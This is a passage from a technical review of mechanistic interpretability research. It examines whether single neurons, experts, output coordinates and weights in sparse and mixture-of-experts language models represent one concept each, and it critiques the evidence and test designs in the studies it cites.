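The correction replaces each neuron's write vector with W vᵢ but keeps its activation, so it can't make a neuron respond to anything new. W is a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix with about 6.6 million entries, compared with 1.3 billion weights in a transcoder with 262,144 features. But the new write vectors are not the original model's, and they may let strong neurons reproduce the average effect of weaker ones that usually fire alongside them. The corrected neurons are therefore a fitted substitute, like a transcoder, though they stay much closer to the model.

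Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the strongest neurons already contain what matters for the model's predictions, and that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to its behavior. The first conclusion is well supported, but the comparison with transcoders is less fair, because the neurons had a linear correction, W, trained partly to lower the KL divergence, and the transcoders did not. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) found that fine-tuning transcoders on KL divergence can improve the model's performance with the transcoder in place. Karvonen found that small corrections after an SAE achieved about 60 percent of the gains from fine-tuning the SAE itself. Giving the transcoders the same linear correction would show how much of the neurons' lead remains. Testing the corrected neurons one layer at a time would show whether the layers' corrections compensate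 for one another, as the end-to-end transcoders did.

### Concepts hidden in combinations

Training on prediction loss creates another problem for native units. A commenter on *Interpretable by Construction* warned that a sparse model can keep lowering its loss by giving combinations of units their own meanings. In the commenter's example, two units encode three animals, with (10, 0) meaning dog, (0, 10) meaning cat, and (10, 10) meaning bird.

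Later layers can read this code easily. If the two units write in perpendicular directions, later neurons receive the units' activations as h₁ and h₂.

| Concept | h₁ | h₂ | ReLU(h₁ − h₂) | ReLU(h₂ − h₁) | ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| bird | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Each of the three later neurons responds to exactly one animal, so the model can leave out a dedicated bird unit without losing anything and use the spare unit for something else. This advantage grows quickly with the number of units. Twenty units can represent twenty concepts if each concept has its own unit, but there are 184,756 ways to choose ten of the twenty units. The layer's output is still an exact sum of its units' contributions. If birds are much rarer than dogs, the first unit's examples will also be mostly about dogs, and its second role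 will be easy to miss.

The commenter suggested training towards a fixed target, such as a set level of loss or the predictions of a larger model. Once the model reaches the target, encoding more meanings brings no further benefit, and a sparsity penalty can push the model towards simpler codes. In the example, a penalty on the number of active units would favor a separate bird unit, because the combined code needs two active units for every bird.

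This remedy works only if the model can reach the target without using all its units. A small model trained to imitate a much larger one may never reach the target, so it would still benefit from packing. Keeping only the top k units active does not help, since this rule penalizes using two of the k units no more than using one. A sparsity penalty can also reduce the number of active units too far, favoring a single "red car" unit over separate units for "red" and "car" if the two concepts often occur together.

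### Testing combinations

The author of *Interpretable by Construction*, whose model runs up to 12 experts per layer on each token, proposed a way to detect such codes. If two experts each represent one concept, the author reasoned, their joint activity should be close to the product of their separate rates:

P(both active) = P(first active) × P(second active)

This test can be wrong in both directions. Suppose one unit detects doctors and another detects hospitals. Each concept occurs in 1 percent of passages, and because doctors often work in hospitals, the two occur together in 0.5 percent. The formula predicts 0.01 percent, so these two monosemantic units fail the test by a factor of 50.

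Units with a hidden code can also pass the test. Suppose 9 percent of inputs concern dogs, 9 percent cats and 1 percent birds. The first unit is active on dogs and birds, and the second on cats and birds, so each is active 10 percent of the time. The product of these rates is 1 percent, which is also how often both units are active at once. The test would find nothing unusual, even though both are active only on birds.

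It is better to test the units' effects. If two units have independent meanings, removing both should usually change later computations by the sum of the changes from removing each one. Let m be the activation of a later neuron or the score of a possible next token. On inputs where both units are active, one can measure m with both units in place (m₁₁), with only one (m₁₀ or m₀₁) and with neither (m₀₀). Their interaction is

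I = m₁₁ − m₁₀ − m₀₁ + m₀₀

For the later neuron that detects birds, I = 5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 5, which reveals the hidden code. Suppose instead that the doctor unit raises the score of "patient" by 1.5, the hospital unit raises it by 2, and together they raise it by 3.5. The interaction is then zero, however often the two concepts occur together. Within the layer itself, the two contributions always add up exactly, so the interaction has to be measured at a later point in the model.

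Normalization steps make most pairs of units interact slightly, so the result should be compared with a baseline from random pairs with similar activations. A layer of 8,192 units has 33.5 million pairs, too many to test one by one. Bushnaq and colleagues use a rough measure that could narrow the search. It combines how strongly two parts of a weight matrix connect to the same neurons with how often both parts are active and important at once. The researchers expect unrelated computations to interact little, because interference between them would produce errors.

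A large interaction does not prove that a unit is polysemantic. Units for "not" and "good" can each have one clear meaning and should still interact strongly, because "not good" means something different from the sum of its parts. Researchers would have to check whether the combined meaning follows from the separate ones, as it does for "not good" but would not if units for "dog" and "cat" together represented a bird.

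The test also misses codes that work by addition. The ambiguous neurons behind the translation "red" in Gemma 3 4B might not interact, even though none of them stands for "red" alone.

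## Models trained to have single-concept units

The contributions of a feed-forward layer's units sum exactly to the layer's output, whether or not the units are monosemantic. To make single units easier to interpret, researchers have built models in which the layer's experts, neurons, output coordinates or individual weights are sparse.

An early attempt changed only the activation function. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues used

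SoLU(h) = h · softmax(h)

Here h is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons, softmax turns that list into positive weights that sum to 1, and the dot means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. A strong input therefore shrinks the outputs of the other neurons. For example, the inputs (4, 1, 1, 1) give outputs of about (3.48, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04). Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) report in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that this increased the share of neurons that respond to one concept without making the model worse at predicting text. But as Korznikov and colleagues point out, Elhage and colleagues warned that lower activations can hide polysemantic neurons instead of removing them. Later layers can still use an activation of 0.04 if their weights are large enough. Most later designs set the outputs of inactive units to exactly zero.

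### One-neuron experts and product keys

Xu Owen He designed PEER, a layer with over a million one-neuron experts, to make models more efficient, and did not test whether the experts are interpretable. Later designs meant to be interpretable use its method of choosing among a huge number of units.

PEER's routing vectors are called product keys because each combines two shared halves. This lets the layer find the best experts in four steps:

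1. A small learned network turns the token's vector x into a query, which the layer splits into two halves.
2. The layer compares the first half with a list of 1,024 half-keys and the second half with another list of 1,024. It keeps the 16 highest scores from each list.
3. Each pairing of a kept first half-key with a kept second half-key identifies one expert, which gives 256 candidates. A candidate's score is the sum of its two half-scores.
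4. The layer runs the 16 candidates with the highest sums and adds up their outputs, weighted by a softmax of the scores.

Eight query networks do this in parallel on the same pool, for a total of 128 experts per token.

The shortcut always finds the best 16 experts, because if an expert's first half-key is not among the top 16 in its list, 16 other experts combine a better first half-key with the same second one and outscore it. The search therefore needs only 2,048 half-length comparisons per query instead of about a million full-length ones. In He's experiments, enlarging the pool from 16,384 to 1,048,576 experts while keeping the number of active experts constant lowered perplexity from 23.47 to 20.64. Nearly every expert in the larger pool was active somewhere in the held-out text.

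The shortcut also ties the experts together. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the two half-scores, expert (i, j) has the score sᵢⱼ = aᵢ + bⱼ, so for every token

s₁₁ + s₂₂ = s₁₂ + s₂₁

Suppose expert (1, 1) detects French and expert (2, 2) detects tax law, and both score 10 on a French text about tax. The scores of experts (1, 2) and (2, 1) must add up to 20, so at least one of them scores 10 or more, whatever it detects. Training can limit the harm, because a one-neuron expert also has its own read direction and can stay inactive even when the router selects it. But the router can't select each expert based only on that expert's concept.

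### Experts built from shared parts

In PEER, every expert has its own weights. Park and colleagues calculate that a million such experts would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer in a model with a stream of 2,048 numbers. Their own design, Monet, has 262,144 experts in every layer but assembles them from shared parts. The "horizontal" version stores 512 bottom parts, which read from the stream, and 512 top parts, which write to it:

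Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢ x + bᵢ) + cⱼ

Any bottom part can combine with any top part, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts, so the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. The "vertical" version instead splits each expert into a left and a right part, each of which supplies half of the expert's neurons and half of its output coordinates.

Sharing parts limits how independent the experts can be. In the horizontal version, the 512 experts that share a bottom part have the same hidden activations and differ only in their outputs. The router selects parts rather than whole experts, and every selected bottom part runs with every selected top part. Whenever experts (1, 1) and (2, 2) run together, (1, 2) and (2, 1) must run too.

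Park and colleagues trained Monet models with 850 million to 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and compared them with ordinary Llama-style models of similar total size. At the largest size, the ordinary model averaged 52.0 percent on eight benchmarks, the vertical version of Monet 51.1 percent and the horizontal version 50.3 percent. The gaps were similar at the smaller sizes, so the design lowers the average score by about one to two percentage points.

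Some of the evidence that the experts are monosemantic comes from the examples with the highest routing scores for each expert. One expert responds to the names of U.S. states and another to chemical formulas. Two experts respond to "Bay", one in the sense of the Bay Area and the other in "Bayesian", which Park and colleagues take as a sign that experts respond to meaning as well as spelling. However, the "Bay Areas" label fits only three of that expert's ten examples. The other seven are the word "Water" in phrases such as "South Florida Water Management District". The top-scoring examples also can't show what the experts do on the rest of their inputs.

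The other evidence comes from removing experts. For each of 14 subject areas, Park and colleagues removed the experts whose routing probability was at least twice as high for that area as for any other. Accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of four-choice exam questions, fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points in the target area and usually changed by less than 1.5 points in other areas. The effect is selective but small, partly because models of this size answer only about 35 percent of the questions correctly. Guessing would get 25 percent, so accuracy has little room to fall.

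The effect was much larger in a version trained on computer code. Removing its Python experts lowered the share of Python problems it solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.1 points for five other programming languages. In a test of toxic language, removing the 4.1 percent of experts most closely associated with it reduced the probability of a toxic continuation after toxic prompts from 93 to 77 percent, with no loss on the benchmarks.

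These experiments are good evidence that groups of experts specialize by topic or language, but they don't test single experts. Each Python expert could respond to several unrelated Python constructs, and removing all the Python experts would still harm only Python. The comparison with ordinary neurons is also uneven. Removing a subject area's neurons from a Llama model damaged other areas more than removing the area's experts from Monet did, but the same selection rule picked out 6 percent of the Llama neurons per area and only 2.2 percent of Monet's experts.

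*Interpretable by Construction* reports more cautiously on a 2026 project that builds on both PEER and Monet. In this design, a router chooses among pools of one-neuron experts. The pools have specialized in areas such as code, biomedical text and academic citations, although nobody labeled the training text by topic. The paper reports that the model does not yet have monosemantic experts, and that knowing what an expert fires on is different from knowing what it computes. The largest runs had under a billion parameters and lasted less than 24 hours on one or two GPUs. The author wants to see the design work with at least 8 billion parameters before trusting it to scale.

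### Sparse neurons inside experts

An independent test gave poor results for both PEER and Monet. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained small eight-layer models to predict the next character in records of chess games. Chess is useful because researchers can check what a unit detects against the actual position on the board. The coverage score is the average, over many board properties, of the F1 score of the single unit that best detects each one. The reconstruction score measures how well the whole board can be rebuilt from the units' activations.

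| Feed-forward layer | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, with the common GELU activation | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, with SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

All the models used about the same number of parameters per token and predicted moves about equally well. Yang and colleagues suspect that PEER and Monet do badly because product keys make the experts' routing scores depend on one another. The algebra above supports the claim that the scores are dependent, but they didn't give the same experts independent keys to test whether this explains the results. They examined hidden activations multiplied by routing weights, whereas Park and colleagues interpret Monet's experts by their routing scores. Monet's poor results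 are therefore more direct evidence that the neurons inside its experts aren't monosemantic than that the experts themselves aren't.

Yang and colleagues' own design, MoE-X, scored highest. It treats a mixture of experts as one very wide feed-forward layer in which the neurons of unselected experts contribute nothing. In an ordinary mixture, though, nearly all the neurons inside a selected expert are active. MoE-X uses ReLU in its experts, which reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

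MoE-X also has a router that favors experts with few active neurons. Counting the active neurons would require running every expert, so the router estimates their number. If an expert's read vectors follow a bell curve, the share of its neurons with a positive input is about

Φ(μ/σ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neurons' inputs for the current token, calculated from summary statistics of the weights, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If two experts have 2,048 neurons each, one with μ/σ = 0 has a predicted 1,024 active neurons and one with μ/σ = −2 has about 47, so the router would choose the second. The router's estimates were accurate, with a correlation stronger than −0.95 between an expert's routing score and its actual number of active neurons.

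Most of the improvement came from ReLU. The standard mixture had a reconstruction score of 0.734, which rose to 0.829 with ReLU alone, 0.740 with the new router alone, and 0.840 with both. Coverage hardly changed. ReLU may help only in a mixture, because a dense layer with ReLU scored lower than one with GELU on both measures. MoE-X also started from the weights of a trained dense model, which may have given it an advantage over other designs.

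Yang and colleagues then trained two sizes of MoE-X on web text and scored descriptions of 1,000 random neurons with the detection test described earlier. They drew the activating passages equally from each tenth of the activation range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. The small MoE-X did about as well as a sparse autoencoder fitted to GPT-2 small, and the medium one did better. The medium model is also larger than GPT-2 small, so its lead may partly reflect size.

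MoE-X lost little prediction quality. On one collection of web text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.42 (lower is better), compared with 18.36 for a standard mixture and 22.83 for GPT-2 small. The medium MoE-X had a perplexity of 14.78, better than the standard mixture's 15.43. Both mixtures have far more parameters than the corresponding dense model.

### Eight neurons at a time

Korznikov and colleagues applied a stricter limit in the Sparse Transformer, the five-layer model that served as a known answer for testing learned features. Its feed-forward layer is

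MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

The TopK step keeps only the K largest activations. In the main model, K is 8 and each layer has 8,192 neurons, which is M = 32 times the width of the residual stream. The model was trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4.

To score 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini described each one from the examples that activated it most strongly, then used the description to predict which of 20 new examples activated it. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5.

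| Model | Width M | Description score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 32 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same width | 32 | 0.667 |
| Dense, same loss | 4 | 0.605 |
| Dense, narrowest | 1 | 0.565 |

The comparison at equal width shows that sparsity accounts for most of the improvement. Width alone raised the dense model's score only from 0.565 to 0.667. But the test favors neurons that rarely fire. Each sparse neuron is active on about one token in a thousand on average, so a random example where it is inactive usually has nothing to do with its concept and is easy to reject. The sampling also favored strong activations. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that each of another 20 neurons activates on a specific concept, but some labels fit weak activations poorly. One neuron activates most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "they saw something beautiful: a rainbow", but it also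 activates at a tenth of its peak on "it" in "Lily didn't like it".

The neurons also form small circuits. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to preserve 95 percent of the probability the model gives "eat" when all other neurons were set to zero. Across 16 prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons, although one prompt failed to reach 95 percent even with 50. A small circuit doesn't always include every neuron that supports a prediction. In one story, three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but the model still gave "mirror" 90 percent of its original probability when those three were removed.

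Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different values of M and K to measure the cost in prediction error. The loss closely followed

L = 1.696 · M^−0.038 · K^−0.015

Making the layer wider or letting more neurons fire therefore lowers the loss, so one can compensate for the other. To keep L constant, M must scale as K^−0.4, since 0.015 / 0.038 is about 0.4. Cutting K eightfold, from 64 to 8, requires a layer 8^0.4 ≈ 2.3 times as wide. The uncertainty in the two exponents puts this factor between about 1.9 and 3.

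The factor of 2.3 compares two sparse models. The overhead is higher relative to an ordinary dense layer, because the main model had to be eight times as wide as a dense model to reach the same loss. The extra neurons add computation even when they are inactive, because the layer has to calculate all 8,192 inputs before it can find the eight largest. Very wide and very sparse layers also have more neurons that almost never fire, 22.9 percent at M = 64 and K = 8 compared with 3.5 percent in the main model.

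In the experiment mentioned earlier, Korznikov and colleagues found polysemantic neurons when they compressed one of these layers into 1,024 dense neurons. The dense layer's error was 7.8 percent of the variance. They measured how active each dense neuron was, on average, when a given sparse neuron fired, and did the same in reverse. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 percent of the activity linked to one sparse neuron, while about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 percent of the activity linked to one dense neuron. One dense neuron combined four sparse neurons that respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", each in a different kind of phrase.

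Superposition predicts this when a layer has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. But the figure of 150 probably overstates the number of concepts per neuron. Eight sparse neurons fire on every token, so a dense neuron that responds to only one of them also becomes linked to the other seven. Sparse neurons that often fired together did tend to share dense neurons.

### Private output coordinates

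The output of an ordinary feed-forward layer has no privileged basis, so its coordinates are arbitrary. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, changed this by giving each expert its own output coordinate. Each selected expert reads the whole residual stream but writes only to its assigned coordinate, a rule they call "read all, write disjoint". Each layer of their main model has 768 experts, one for each coordinate of the stream. The router selects 38 experts for each token, and each expert uses eight hidden neurons to compute a single number.

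The design was first tested on an artificial task with 32 hidden causes. Each cause produces two noisy strings of bits, and the network has to predict the second from the first. A dense network, a standard mixture and the new design all predicted about 97.8 percent of the bits correctly. In both mixtures, the choice of experts carried about 3.0 of the 3.5 nats of information needed to identify the cause, so both routers had learned the causes about equally well. But the experts' outputs overlapped in the standard mixture, and each output coordinate was associated with more causes than in the new design. Specialized routing therefore does not guarantee that an individual output coordinate has a clear meaning.

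For language, they trained 19-layer models on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and source code. A language model described each coordinate from its 20 strongest passages and rated how well the description fitted the next 20. Some descriptions are so broad that they fit almost anything, so the researchers also rated how well a description of a different coordinate fitted the same passages. If r is the rating of the right description and q is the rating of the wrong one, both between 0 and 1, then

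specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

| Units | Right description (r) | Wrong description (q) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of Wide Experts, coordinates | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |
| Dense model, coordinates | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture, coordinates | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |
| Dense model, SAE features | 0.570 | 0.159 | 0.489 |

The right descriptions fitted about equally well in all the models, and slightly better in the standard mixture. The new design's advantage comes mainly from the low ratings of the wrong descriptions, which means that its coordinates respond to more distinct kinds of text. Randomly rotating the axes lowered the new design's specificity to 0.384 but barely changed that of the dense model or the standard mixture. This is direct evidence that the rule gives the coordinates a meaning that arbitrary axes lack.

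The dense model's arbitrary coordinates are a weak baseline. The SAE is a better one, and the difference from it is within the margin of error. Mankash and colleagues did not test the dense model's neurons. Under their rule, 730 of the 768 coordinates receive nothing from the layer on any given token, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of private coordinates from that of a sparse output. It also covers only each coordinate's 40 strongest passages.

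The average loss was 2.417 for the new design, 2.452 for the dense model and 2.22 for the standard mixture. The new design and the dense model used almost the same computation per token, although the new design had 274 million parameters and the dense model had 104 million. The standard mixture used 3.3 percent more computation than the new design and had a third more parameters, but its loss was about 0.2 lower, which is a large gap compared with the 0.035 between the other two models. Restricting where experts can write seems to increase the loss substantially.

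The coordinates can influence predictions. After "A right angle is 90", the model predicts "degrees". Mankash and colleagues took the seven largest positive coordinate values from this prompt, multiplied them by 1.5 and added them while the model processed "A rectangle has four". This changed the top prediction from "sides" to "degrees". None of 500 comparable random sets of coordinates did so. However, removing a four-coordinate path that supports "degrees" in the original prompt lowered that word's probability only from 0.715 to 0.670, so most of the support comes from elsewhere.

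The experts' outputs stay separate only within one layer. Coordinate 402 in layer 3 and coordinate 402 in layer 7 both add to the same number in the residual stream, even if they respond to different concepts. Later layers receive the sum, so superposition could return across layers even if every coordinate within a layer had one meaning.

### Sparse connections

A neuron in an ordinary layer can read from and write to every coordinate of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI removed most of these connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many coordinates.

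The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on/off switch and trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. Switching a node off fixed it at its average activation. At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

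The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, which raises the score of the matching closing mark. The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections in the whole model, so tracing everything they do looks feasible.

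Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. The model decides whether a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The unpruned model did make this mistake. Unmatched open brackets in an earlier comment should have the opposite effect, and they did make the model close a flat list with two brackets.

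Only some of the nodes in the quotation-mark circuit were monosemantic across the whole training text. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to ever match the best dense ones.

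### Whether the pruned circuits are faithful

Pruning looks for any set of nodes that gives the right answers, and that set may work differently from the full model. A 2026 replication with models trained on simple English stories found clear cases of this. In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, and pruning found a circuit of about 10 nodes. The researcher then changed the required answers to "is" after male names and "when" after female names, which makes no sense as English. Pruning still found a circuit of only about 30 nodes with over 95 percent accuracy.

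Another task had two people in each sentence, always of opposite genders, and the right pronoun referred to the first. A circuit could solve this by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. The full model doesn't rely on that shortcut, since it was right 81 percent of the time when both people had the same gender. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that gave almost no probability to the right pronoun in same-gender sentences. Some nodes also changed roles. One responded positively to male names in the full model and negatively to female names in the circuit.

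These findings show that a small, readable and accurate circuit can still misrepresent the model. They apply less directly to the circuits for Python code, because the replication replaced the removed nodes' activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. In the replication, using averages produced larger circuits that may have been more faithful to the model. The researcher attributes the problem to the pruning method and does not conclude whether sparse weights make models easier to understand. The mistakes with long lists are stronger evidence than circuit size, because they occurred in the complete model.

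Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided pruning by testing individual weights on ordinary text. They set one feed-forward weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied and measured how much of the lost accuracy this restored.

For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0002, the rule accounts for 80 percent of the effect. If restoring it only everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0009, the other positions account for 10 percent. A rule passes if it accounts for at least 75 percent and the other positions account for at most 25 percent. It may not cover more than half of all positions, since a rule that always applies would pass automatically.

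In one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, 15 percent of the nonzero weights had rules that held up reliably across ten new samples of text. In a pair of models trained on simple stories, the figure was 9.6 percent for the sparse model and 1.5 percent for the dense one. It was 0.4 percent for Pythia-70m, which is also dense. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the two sparse models met this standard.

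This is better evidence for sparse weights than the pruned circuits, because it covers general text and includes a dense model with the same architecture. But 85 percent of the nonzero weights failed even in the best model. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight does then. A neuron whose weights all passed could still be polysemantic if different weights mattered for unrelated reasons.

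### The scale of the tests

| Design | Sparse unit | Largest language model tested | Evidence about single units |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEER | expert | one layer replaced in an ordinary transformer | none from language |
| Monet | expert | 4.1 billion parameters | selected examples |
| *Interpretable by Construction* | expert | under 1 billion parameters | not yet shown |
| MoE-X | neuron | 555 million parameters active per token | descriptions of 1,000 neurons |
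| Sparse Transformer | neuron | five layers, trained on children's stories | descriptions of 100 neurons |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | output coordinate | 274 million parameters | descriptions of 1,900 coordinates |
| Weight-sparse transformers | connection | tens of millions of nonzero weights | circuits and tests of single weights |

The Sparse Transformer, which has a high description score, is among the smallest of these models, and the largest has some of the weakest evidence about single units. The Sparse Transformer's training text matters as much as its size. It was trained on children's stories, which involve far fewer concepts than the web, so 8,192 neurons per layer may be enough to give most of those concepts their own neuron. Width alone isn't enough, since the dense model of the same width scored only 0.667. A model trained on general text would have to represent many more concepts,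 and the Sparse Transformer's results don't show whether its neurons would be as easy to describe. Korznikov and colleagues say that the Sparse Transformer's neurons cover mostly surface grammar, characters' states and simple story conventions, and that abstract reasoning and world knowledge are beyond a model of this size.

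## Whether whole experts have one function

Developers build most mixture-of-experts models to predict text better with the same computation, and their training doesn't reward experts for being easy to describe. Researchers have claimed that the neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than those in dense layers, and that each expert as a whole does one job. Either claim can be true without the other. An expert could have 1,024 monosemantic neurons, each for a different and unrelated concept, or it could run only on Java code while each of its neurons responded to several unrelated Java constructs.

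### A toy model with a router

The first claim has some support from artificial data. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, added a router to the small networks that Elhage and colleagues had trained to compress and restore lists of concepts. The dense network had 20 hidden dimensions to store 100 possible concepts. The mixtures also had 20, divided among their experts.

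| Network | Dimensions per expert | Experts active per input |
|---|---|---|
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 |

Superposition was measured as the number of concepts stored per dimension:

(1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m

Here k is the number of active experts, pₑ is how often expert e runs, and m is its number of dimensions. The squared size of its weights, ‖Wᵉ‖², is roughly the number of concepts it stores, because each fully stored concept adds about 1. A value above 1 for the whole formula means superposition. The value was highest in the dense network, where any concept can overlap with any other. It fell as the number of experts rose, probably because two concepts can't interfere if the router sends them to different experts.

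The share of active experts was 25, 20 and 25 percent in the three mixtures, so this experiment varied the number and size of the experts but barely changed how sparse the routing was. A second set of experiments made routing sparser by running one expert per input and adding more experts. Overlap usually fell in those experiments too, but the networks had only two or three concepts.

The mixtures also restored their inputs less accurately than the dense network at every level of sparsity. The dense network stored more concepts than it had dimensions, while the mixtures stored only about one per dimension, so part of the reduction came from leaving concepts out. The formula is also ambiguous, because Chaudhari and colleagues define pₑ both as the probability that an expert runs and as its average routing weight. Dividing by k gives a true average for the probabilities, which add up to k.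 But the routing weights add up to 1, so dividing them by k would make the value for 20 experts five times too low.

In this study, "monosemantic" means only that the directions representing different concepts don't overlap, and those directions don't have to line up with individual neurons. Even by this standard, 461 of 1,000 experts, from 100 networks with ten experts each, stored no concept cleanly.

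### One-neuron probes in language models

*The Expert Strikes Back* tested the first claim on six mixture-of-experts models and six dense models. Its 58 concepts covered parts of speech, LaTeX, program code and simple properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept, the researchers collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of the concept. They trained k-sparse probes on every dense layer and every expert, and reported the best probe's F1 score.

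Probes that used a single neuron often scored close to 1 on the mixtures and clearly lower on the dense models. The gap narrowed as the probes used more neurons. Mixtures with sparser routing scored higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts per layer, did better than Mixtral, which runs 2 of 8. To check whether the mixtures did better just because they have more parameters, the researchers compared OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token, with the dense OLMo-7B. OLMoE still scored higher, and they concluded that sparse routing matters more than capacity.

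The design favors the mixtures in two ways. First, the researchers balanced the two classes before routing, but each expert's probe used only the tokens that the router sent to that expert, so its classes could be unbalanced. If 90 percent of an expert's tokens contain the concept, a probe that always predicts the concept has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.95. The same probe scores 0.67 in a dense layer, where the classes stay balanced. Second, choosing the best expert for each concept favors experts whose tokens the router has already sorted, so a high score may be due to both the router and the neuron.

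The filter also leaves out missed cases. If only a fifth of all numerals reach an expert, a neuron that detects every numeral that reaches it has a recall of 100 percent in the test but 20 percent across the layer. Since an expert adds nothing to the output when it doesn't run, the test should keep all 5,000 tokens and count the neuron's activation as zero wherever its expert is inactive, rather than exclude those tokens.

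OLMoE's other advantage is a wider choice of neurons and experts. It has 64 × 1,024 × 16 = 1,048,576 neurons, about three times as many as OLMo-7B's 352,256. The researchers also picked the best of 1,024 experts in OLMoE but the best of only 32 layers in OLMo-7B. Each expert had a small test set, because an expert receives an eighth of the tokens on average, or 625, and a quarter of these, about 156, are for testing. If every probe in both models had a true accuracy of 85 percent, the best of 1,024 experts would score about 94 percent by luck alone, while the best of 32 layers with 1,250 test tokens each would score about 87 percent. This assumes that the probes' errors are independent and that the same test tokens determine both the choice of expert and its reported score.

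The trend with sparser routing has the same weakness. Mixtral has 256 experts to choose from, and each receives a quarter of the tokens on average. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144, and each receives a sixteenth, so both luck and filtering would give Qwen3-30B-A3B an advantage.

*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) later repeated the comparison with much larger samples, about 50,000 tokens per class, for properties such as a casual writing style. The mixtures still had a wide lead with one neuron, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But this study also tested only the tokens routed to each expert.

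Neurons in experts are probably more monosemantic than those in dense models, though these probes can't show by how much. The earlier test of two-word phrases on ordinary web text also supports this, since neurons in Gemma 4's routed experts did far better on it than those in dense models.

### Labels from an expert's strongest outputs

*The Expert Strikes Back* then turns to whole experts. A router may select an expert that goes on to write almost nothing, so the researchers ranked passages by the largest value of

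gᵢ(x) ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

which is the length of the vector that expert i actually adds to the residual stream. A language model read 20 of the top 40 passages, along with the tokens the expert promoted most, and wrote a one-sentence label. Another model used the label to sort ten more of the top passages from ten top passages of other experts. The researchers labeled every expert in 14 layers of three models, and most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

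Some labels are very narrow. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE closes LaTeX brackets, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. But 40 passages are a tiny sample. The researchers ran about 2 million tokens through each model, and an average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of them. A label's fit to all 40 peaks is weak evidence that it fits the rest, and the same problem makes top examples misleading for neurons.

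In one of the failures, a dominant pattern hid others. The label for an expert in layer 11 of OLMoE was about common abbreviations, because 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.". The expert was also active on "j" before "ungle", on the drive letters in file paths, and inside web addresses. The label had perfect precision on the test passages but a recall of only 0.3. A broader label, such as "completing words and symbols from a first letter", might have covered all these cases.

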